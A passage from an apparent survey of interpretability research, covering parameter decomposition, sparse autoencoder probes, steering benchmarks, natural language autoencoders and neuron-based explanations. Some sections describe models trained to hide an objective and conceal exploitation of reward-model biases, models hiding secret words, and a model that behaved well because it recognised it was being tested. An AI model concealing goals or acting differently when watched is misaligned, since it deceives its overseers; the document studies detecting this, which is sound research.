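The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", even for "The lady lost", which Bushnaq and colleagues had not used for the pruning. But the full model also contains subcomponents that favour other words and others that suppress those words. The two can cancel out, as in the earlier example of "tea" and "coffee", so a graph that omits both makes it look as though nothing competed with "her". Random masking alone didn't solve the problem, since it produced a 14-subcomponent graph for the princess prompt that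 also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masking.

An ablation in the bracket example supports this account. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the second layer's attention outputs from the 158-subcomponent graph, simple masking still gave ">" a probability of about 1. Adversarial masking gave it 0.021, close to the 0.015 in the original model. A researcher using only simple masking would have concluded that this layer was unnecessary.

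Bushnaq and colleagues point out that simple graphs often do better on the task than the model, and take this as a further sign that the graphs are unfaithful. This comparison is less convincing, because the 150-subcomponent graph also gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when everything else is absent. Both kinds of pruning select for a high probability on the right word, not for a match with the model's 0.586, so both can overshoot it.

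The difference in size also depends on the penalty on importance, because a higher penalty removes more subcomponents. The penalty was 1.0 with simple masking and 0.09 with adversarial masking for the princess prompt, and 0.1 and 0.05 for the bracket prompt. The ratio of 150 to 6 is therefore partly due to the penalty, and the collapse under adversarial masking is stronger evidence that the small graph is incomplete.

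The large graphs are also incomplete, since adversarial masking still lowers the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443. The small graphs are still useful summaries, because their members are almost exactly the strongest contributors in the large princess graph. They are misleading only if a reader concludes that the rest of the network plays no part.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers find a subnetwork by masking everything else without an adversarial search, as in much of the earlier work on circuits. That would include circuits of SAE latents, where researchers test faithfulness by setting every node outside the circuit to its average at once. The argument is plausible, but the evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, and they did not run the adversarial test on circuits found by other methods.

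### Grouping subcomponents into components

Each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, while a mechanism such as bracket closing uses many matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group subcomponents into larger parameter components, using a cost that measures how much information it takes to describe what the network uses:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i)$$

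Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens that require at least one member of group $i$, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in the group. The first term measures how much information it takes to name the group each time it is needed, and the second measures how much it takes to describe the group's contents. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose there are about 1,000 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits, and $\alpha$ is 1. Two subcomponents, each needed on 100 tokens, take 2 × 100 × 11 = 2,200 bits to describe if they stay separate. If they overlap on 90 of those tokens, a merged group is active on 110 tokens and takes 110 × 12 = 1,320 bits, so merging them is better. If they overlap on only 10, the merged group is active on 190 tokens and takes 190 × 12 = 2,280 bits, so they should stay separate.

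The procedure starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs of groups, usually choosing the pair that most reduces the objective being minimised. It selects the grouping at the point where further merging no longer reduces that objective. In the bracket example, it grouped subcomponents from two attention layers that all respond to left angle brackets.

Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, compared two criteria for grouping subcomponents. Grouping them by when they are active together recovered the known mechanisms of small networks better than grouping them by their effects on the output's gradients, contrary to the prediction. The first criterion is simpler and is the one Bushnaq and colleagues use.

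The grouping method counts only cases where subcomponents are important on the same token, so it can miss a mechanism that combines a query at one token with a key at an earlier one. Grouping also does little to improve reproducibility. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared whole rank-one matrices across random seeds, the average similarity to the closest match was 0.28, and for groups it was 0.32. They rarely used the groups in their analyses because most subcomponents were interpretable without them.

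### Editing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent has one clear role, changing it should change only one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model end every emoticon with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". They couldn't change what follows every colon, because most colons don't begin an emoticon.

They found six subcomponents in the third feedforward layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon and barely respond to the same character elsewhere. They chose one and replaced its output vector $U_c$ with a vector $U_{\text{new}}$ that raises the score of "o":

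$$W' = W + (U_{\text{new}} - U_c)\,V_c^\top$$

The input vector $V_c$ stays the same, so the edit has a large effect only where the subcomponent was already active.

For comparison, they trained the same weight matrix with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that learns a small low-rank addition to the weights. The training rewarded predicting "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalised changes to the predictions on the 20 tokens before and after it. They measured side effects as the KL divergence from the original model on those nearby tokens and on all other text.

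| Comparison with the manual edit | Side effects on nearby tokens | Side effects on other text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 10 examples | Smaller | Larger |
| LoRA, 947 examples | Smaller | Smaller |

The manual edit therefore has an advantage only when training examples are scarce and the text is unlike them. It also depends on a decomposition that took more compute than training the model. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model had a few highly specialised subcomponents. They also say the edit is a first attempt and could probably be improved.

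The test also favours the edit by measuring success only on tokens where the chosen subcomponent was important, so it doesn't show what happens to emoticons that depend on the other five subcomponents.

The exploratory hackathon project *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* trained the same model through its subcomponents instead of editing one by hand. Performance improved when training was restricted to the single subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. This is weak evidence that the labels can guide fine-tuning, since it comes from one informal case.

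### Earlier results on small transformers

In November 2025, before VPD, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted VPD's predecessor, SPD, to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They first used a two-layer attention model whose mechanism they could work out in advance. Each input contained a special token twice, once at a random position and once at the end, and the model had to output the token that followed the first copy. It can do this by first recording, at the position after the first copy, that the previous token was the special one. At the final position, it can then find the marked position and copy the identity of the token there.

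The decomposition recovered both steps. Five of the six matrices needed only one subcomponent each, active mostly at the expected positions. The last value matrix used 11, with about five active at a time, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The output matched almost exactly, so checking it alone would have missed that the attention patterns matched much worse in the first layer (a KL divergence of 0.385) than in the second (0.002).

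Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little text, a decomposition can write a new shortcut into weights that the sentences don't use. To discourage this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time, so that no shortcut could rely on the other layers also being replaced.

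Ninety-six subcomponents were active. In the first feedforward layer, two were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Removing one athlete's directions from the original weights greatly reduced the probability of the correct sport for that athlete and had little effect on the other athlete or on 100 unrelated facts. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods when given "The most famous athlete in golf is", so the edit affected the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete.

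Christensen and Smith suggest that the network may store these facts in its first feedforward layer. But the same results could occur if the subcomponents helped the model recognise the names and later layers supplied the sports. Asking the edited model for Woods's nationality would help distinguish these explanations, since damage to name recognition should affect that answer too.

### Influence is not computation

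Finding the subcomponents behind a prediction doesn't show how they combine. An attribution graph shows how strongly one part influenced another on one input, but not the function that connects them. Suppose subcomponents $a$ and $b$ both equal 1. One later unit computes $a + b$, and another computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is positive only if both are present. At this input, both units have a slope of 1 with respect to $a$ and $b$, so the edges are identical. But if $a$ becomes 0, the first unit falls from 2 to 1 and the second from 1 to 0.

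The edges also rely on gradients, which can miss large effects, as in attribution patching. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, the edge from the query is close to zero even if removing the query would redirect the attention completely.

Bushnaq and colleagues made a rough first estimate of how subcomponents interact inside the feedforward layers from how often two of them strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. Many of the large interactions were within groups or involved a few subcomponents that interact with nearly everything, which would make the full computation easier to describe. The second layer, which they also used for their attention studies, had especially many interactions, and they suspect its decomposition is somewhat faulty.

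Nobody has yet shown that explanations of single prompts combine into an explanation of the whole model, which is the main promise of VPD's strict masking rule. The pronoun graphs would allow a simple first test. Together they contain 215 different subcomponents, counting each position separately. If the explanations combine as intended, a model restricted to those 215 should still predict "her" for the princess and "his" for the prince, even when an adversary partly restores the other subcomponents.

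## Whether features beat simpler methods on real tasks

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's true features, but they can still test whether the features they extract are useful. If SAE latents match the concepts a network uses, they should help people detect a concept, steer the output or work out why a model misbehaves. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that if SAEs will eventually serve such ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They wanted a task that people could describe without mentioning interpretability, and a fair comparison with the best simple method, because a high score alone may only mean that the task is easy.

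### Detecting harmful requests

The researchers chose the task of detecting when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful, even if a jailbreak disguises the request. The simple method was a linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers expected a probe restricted to a few SAE latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

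The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some harmless prompts quoted dangerous text but only asked the model to count the words or list synonyms, so a probe could not succeed by spotting dangerous words alone.

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an area under the ROC curve of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single SAE latents did much worse. Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, contrary to the prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

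Some of the loss comes from the SAE's reconstruction. An ordinary linear probe on the reconstructed activations scored 0.002 lower than one on the originals for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. That probe could use every direction, so the drop can't come from restricting the probe to a few latents.

The baseline already scored 0.999, so SAEs could hardly have done better. Smith and colleagues had also used SAEs to clean the data. In an early version of the dataset, a latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless ones contained questions. A linear probe trained on that version would presumably have learned the same shortcut and generalised less well.

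They found the result disheartening but not decisive. They made SAE research a lower priority because of this result, other negative results, and known problems such as absorption, but they kept SAEs as one tool among others.

### Probing 113 datasets

A single task may suit SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 datasets to test whether a practitioner who already has five ordinary probing methods would gain anything by adding SAE probes. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method with the best validation score, and only that method's test score counts. The datasets later became the basis of sae-probes, the most reliable benchmark in Chanin's audit.

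Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A practitioner who chooses by validation score picks the SAE probe and loses 0.02 on the test data. This procedure therefore excludes SAE wins that someone could identify only after seeing the test results.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked SAE probes on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested harder conditions, with as few as two training examples, class splits as uneven as 5% to 95%, or up to half of the labels flipped at random. SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these settings. For the flipped labels, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because they could not use corrupted validation data to choose between probes.

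SAE probes also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English text, but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French. It never fired on the French phrase, so it represented something narrower than its label suggested.

An earlier positive result depended on a weak baseline. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each latent's highest value over a whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% when they used only the last token. But the baseline probe still read only the last token. When it could also use the whole text, through a learned attention pattern, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern in which promising results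 disappeared after a serious search for a better baseline.

### Steering towards 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of SAE latents and had a language model write 144 training examples per concept. They scored steering from 0 to 2 by combining ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and Wang and colleagues later adopted this score.

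| Method | Detection (area under ROC curve) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent that supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

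Bad labels explain much of the SAEs' poor detection. When the researchers used the training examples to find a better latent for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Counting words scored nearly as well, at 0.914, which shows how easy the artificial texts were to classify. These latents were no better at steering, though. The linear probe beat SAEs at detection but was worse at steering.

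Prompting is the right comparison for anyone who wants to control a model, but it provides little evidence about whether features are real, because developers train these models to follow prompts. Difference in means is a more informative comparison for that question because, like SAE steering, it adds a single direction to the activations. It scored higher than SAE steering, though its score of 0.239 out of 2 is also poor.

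In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs. They matched latents to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches per site and chose a separate steering strength for each match. On several sites, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, though it remained below prompting.

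This comparison favors SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts that some latent matched well, while the LoRA score comes from the original concepts. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, which suggests they were easier. The experiment still shows that carefully selected latents can steer far better than a random sample of labelled ones.

### Known and unknown concepts

A supervised probe learns from examples of the concept it has to detect, and it can use any direction in the activations. SAE training uses no such examples, so an SAE's loss to a probe doesn't show that its latents are unreal. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, a hypothesis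 that need not be true.

A DeepMind researcher replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that a large gap means the SAE failed to isolate it, whatever the reason. Both points can be true, because the gap is good evidence that SAEs are the wrong tool for this task but weak evidence about which features the network has.

Marks sees more promise in cases where nobody has data that isolates the unwanted concept. In one such case, SHIFT removed a classifier's reliance on gender. Another commenter doubted that such cases would often arise if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. The two disagree partly about future models, for which suitable data may be harder to obtain.

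SAEs might also reveal problems nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, including many with the label "grammatical". A majority vote of three language models put the share of wrong labels at 25%. Another latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop.

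Logistic regression could also reveal both flaws, and Kantamneni and colleagues count this against SAEs. But they noticed the flaws through the SAE latents first, so they knew what to look for when they examined the baseline. A fairer test of discovery would give two groups the same unfamiliar data, one with SAEs and one without, and count what each group found.

### SAEs in audits

Researchers at Anthropic use SAEs when a model's transcripts show worrying behaviour. They look for latents that are active during that behaviour, such as ones for distress or awareness of being tested, and then search for those latents in other transcripts. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations, many of which reflect only syntax or particular words.

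To reduce this number, Der, Kamath and Thompson (in the same set of updates as Goel and colleagues) averaged the activations over each whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test, a model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 was 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. In 77% of comparisons, a language model judge preferred the new latents as a description of a turn. They were worse for identifying the right turn out of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary latents, because they dropped the specific words.

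Researchers have created a test with a known answer by training a model to hide an objective and asking auditors to find it. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model then learned to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

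*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which an SAE helped AI auditors. The auditors succeeded when the SAE's training text included the invented documents and failed when it did not, so the SAE may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search those documents. Marks also notes that ordinary semantic search, which finds text by meaning, was a strong baseline in the original audit.

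### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, replaced the SAE's dictionary with English. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of a word's embedding and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the verbaliser for a small reconstruction error:

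$$r = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

This reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train the verbaliser to imitate summaries written by Claude, then penalise it for drifting too far from that style. The NLAs explain 30–40% of the variance after the first stage and 60–80% at the end of training.

In the hidden-objective audit, an AI auditor had to discover that the model knew its reward-model biases were a documented phenomenon. NLAs helped even when the auditor had no access to the model's training data. The website Noqta reports a success rate of 12–15% with NLAs and under 3% for the baselines. An SAE trained on general text did not reliably help in any configuration. It had latents for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

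This is a real advantage over SAEs, but the set-up helped the NLA in two ways. First, the researchers used a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA at a later layer did not mention reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so its output might have come partly from information in its own weights rather than from the activation.

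When auditors could search the pretraining text that contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and NLAs added nothing.

### Whether the text is true

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. Suppose a verbaliser mentions a particular Korean king whenever a text concerns his dynasty. The reconstructor can learn to treat the name as a sign of the dynasty and rebuild the activation well, even if the text never mentions the king.

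Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs often made false claims about the input text, and that these stayed about equally common throughout training while reconstruction improved. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred over several tokens. On average, deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. They found little sign of a hidden code in the descriptions, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction.

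Researchers can easily check an NLA description's claims about the input against the text, but they need other evidence for claims about what a model "believes". When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated responses, and they found such examples.

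#### Awareness of being tested

The evidence is less direct for the claim that NLAs reveal when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA descriptions at 50 tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

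This rule magnifies small error rates. If one description in 1,000 wrongly refers to an evaluation, the share of flagged transcripts is $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%. A result just above 5% is therefore weak evidence. On ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as 14%. Noqta reports rates of 16% on tests involving destructive code and 26% on a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% on real conversations. The 16% and 26% rates are harder to dismiss as noise.

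The rate also rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would behave the same way. Prompts that look artificial but clearly come from a real user, such as exam questions a student has copied out, would help distinguish between the two representations.

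#### Testing the verbaliser

Researchers can test whether a verbaliser gets a secret from the activations or from its own training by using one that was never trained on the secret. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that a natural language autoencoder still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model without retraining. When they studied models trained to conceal a secret word, descriptions of the difference between such a model's activations and the original's revealed the word in most cases.

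A verbaliser might also work out an answer that the activation doesn't directly contain. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) limits this by having one system turn the activation into text without seeing any question, and another answer questions from that text alone. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds the baseline of asking the model itself. For one task, identifying a writer's native language from an English essay, the researchers asked the model in 32 different ways. A natural language autoencoder shows hidden knowledge only if it reveals something that such questions don't.

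### Changes in priorities

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (late 2025), Nanda explained why his team at DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team had spent most of 2024 on SAEs. Nanda felt he had learned little while it was only improving reconstruction and interpretability scores, and he found practical tasks more informative. He concluded that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but performed worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

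Nanda's example of useful work was an Anthropic test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed perfectly behaved because it recognised when it was being evaluated. Researchers subtracted a direction computed from the difference between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, and could then observe misbehaviour again. Nanda now favours short periods of open exploration, typically two weeks, followed by an objective task to check whether the findings are true and useful.

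Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic plan to use NLAs in future pre-release audits to check whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. They suggest using NLA descriptions to generate hypotheses, then testing these with other methods that may require more resources.

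## Whether learned features are the right unit

There are two possible reasons why SAE latents do worse than simple probes on so many practical tasks. Networks may contain the sparse linear features that SAEs are designed to find, but SAEs may extract them badly. Or networks may be organised in some other way, so that even a perfect SAE would divide them into the wrong units. Researchers who suspect the latter have proposed studying a network's neurons, curved structures that span several dimensions, or contents bound to roles.

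### What superposition predicts

"Superposition" has two meanings. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives Paul Smolensky's 1990 definition, under which a network uses superposition if it represents "A and B" as the sum of its representations of A and B. The hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues adds that the network has more features than dimensions. Otherwise, a suitable choice of axes could separate the features, and researchers wouldn't need a dictionary with more entries than the space has dimensions.

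If a network is crowded, meaning short of room for its features, its neurons should combine features that rarely occur together, whether or not those features are related. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and they look for other units because neurons can be polysemantic in this way. But neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than crowding, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Toy models are still good evidence that training can produce crowding, but polysemantic neurons are weak evidence that it has done so in a particular network.

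### The case for neurons

In many current language models, a feedforward neuron computes two numbers from the layer's input $x$ and multiplies them:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g^\top x)\,(u^\top x)$$

SiLU barely changes large positive numbers and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. Since $a$ can be positive or negative, the neuron can write in two opposite directions, called its "poles".

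Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that previous circuit research used the feedforward layer's output as its neuron baseline. That output is the sum of the vectors $a\,w$ from all the layer's neurons. The values $a$ are a more natural choice because the non-linear step acts on each neuron separately.

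In Llama 3.1 8B, using these values made circuits for subject–verb agreement about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also switched to an attribution method that holds the non-linear factors fixed during a single backward pass. With both changes, a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful and complete, and it was about the same size as circuits of SAE latents.

They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the top prediction. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. This is good evidence that some neurons have the roles their descriptions suggest, but it leaves more than 200 neurons in the circuit unexplained.

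#### The classic examples

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that the best-known evidence for superposition, some of which he helped find, was a mistake. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car in a hidden form for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it.

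He attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to architectural problems and weak tools. Almost none were easy to interpret in the original network. In a network with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes, which tests crowding more directly. If crowding were the cause, the smaller networks should have combined unrelated things. He reports that they learned broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had one for each kind. This is the best argument in the essay, although it concerns image classifiers and relies on his own judgement of which neurons make sense.

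For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. He explains most apparent exceptions by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job grows in small steps. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

A few intermediate steps can connect almost any two concepts, which weakens this explanation. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way during training, which is better evidence than a connection proposed afterwards. A blind test would also help. Raters could see pairs of jobs, some from the same neuron and some from different neurons, and judge which pairs are related.

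#### Modes, descriptions and simulation

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper of November 10, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feedforward networks, called experts. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations in each forward pass, the loss rose by 2.9%.

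If the loss started at 2.0, a rise of 2.9% would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6%. In the earlier example, where ten times the compute lowered the loss from 2.2 to 2.0, this rise would be equivalent to cutting the training compute by about half. The remaining neurons therefore account for most of the model's performance, but the weak activations still contribute.

Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron on a given text and which later neurons use its output. They then group the neuron's firings with similar connections into "modes", each meant to represent one computational role. A neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons in Qwen had one mode, or one much more important than the rest. PURE, the earlier method for image classifiers, also grouped a neuron's firings by their circuits, but looked only at the neurons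 that feed into it.

A clustering method might find a few coherent modes in anything, so the paper also includes random directions as baselines. Each random direction mixes many neurons and should have no clear role of its own. If these directions had modes as few and as coherent as those of neurons, that structure would come from the text or the method, as it did for some SAEs trained on random networks.

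The researchers also tested written descriptions of neurons. A language model that read only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with SAE labels, this test is easier than the same task on ordinary text, where most passages don't activate the neuron. If the neuron fired in 3% of passages and the model's accuracy stayed the same, only about 37% of the passages it flagged would activate the neuron.

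Simulation is a harder test because it measures whether predicted activations can replace the real ones. Ablating a neuron damages the network's predictions. Tigges and colleagues replaced the ablated activations with ones that a model predicted token by token from the neuron's description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. If ablation does 10 units of damage and 8 are repairable, a score of 73% means repairing 5.8 units, or 58% of the total. The figure also covers only strong activations. Even so, it is more informative than a detection score because it weights errors by how much they affect the network's predictions.

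A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Each description therefore captures something that strongly activates its neuron, but it may not cover every kind of input that does.

#### Strong activations and the meaning of "one concept"

The case for neurons is strongest when they activate strongly. Tigges and colleagues find that a neuron has most of its influence above the 97th percentile of its activations or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are more precise in those ranges. Cammarata says counting weaker activations usually adds related topics. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He also says the 90% figure depends on the threshold and on what counts as one thing, and warns against relying on it too heavily.

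Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also makes the figure more favourable. A neuron with one clear function when positive and an unrelated one when negative has two clean poles, but it is polysemantic by the usual definition.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons by what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are almost unrelated, but the neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases. Researchers who looked only at its inputs would therefore count two functions, although its output suggests only one.

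Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is weaker than saying that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could add different concepts on different occasions. They report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that selected neurons steer about as well as trained methods. The neurons generally beat keyword search at detecting harmful text but usually lose to trained classifiers, much like SAE latents.

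#### Replies

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the sparsity result on 23 models. The 92.2% figure leaves out a "shared expert", a feedforward network that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues did not ablate. With its neurons included, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12% for the same rise in loss.

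The reply also measured how many neurons models without experts need to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%.

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed for a complete account of one token falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow, but the number rises twentyfold. Both sides can find support in these results, since larger models use their neurons more sparsely but each account includes more of them. Arora and colleagues' 200-neuron circuits don't contradict this, because they only have to preserve the choice between two verb forms.

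inneratom-ai also found that expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two MoE models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent cleanness came from the sorting. The reply did not test this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on the token.

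testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern. People want interpretability to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so neuron descriptions should also work on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. SAE labels face the same test, and the earlier probe that missed "living room" in French shows how they can fail it.

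*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that principal components explain AlexNet, an older image classifier, more completely than neurons do and are easier for people to understand. So neurons aren't always the best unit. The result is weaker evidence about newer networks, since Cammarata argues that changes in architecture made neurons readable.

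### Curves instead of separate directions

Some properties, such as length or time, vary continuously. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, compare this count with the width, and determine whether the next word fits.

Researchers found ten latents that track the character count. Each fires over a range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters, and usually two are active at once. The researchers also averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold because a single number specifies a position on it.

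Representing the character count along a curve allows a direction to respond most strongly to 42 characters and less to both 30 and 55. A straight line would be simpler, but any dot product along it could only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant. Attention heads use the curvature to detect the end of a line. They rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a particular offset, and the match is strongest when a certain number of characters remain.

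Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by intervention. Ablating the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count directly, by replacing the average activation for the real count, $\mu_{42}$, with the average for another count $c$:

$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

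#### How an SAE divides a curve

A circle of radius 1 shows why an SAE might need many latents for one curve. Suppose $n$ latents point in evenly spaced directions and only one may be active at a time. The worst-placed point is halfway between two latents, at an angle of $180°/n$ from each, and its squared error is

$$\sin^2(180°/n)$$

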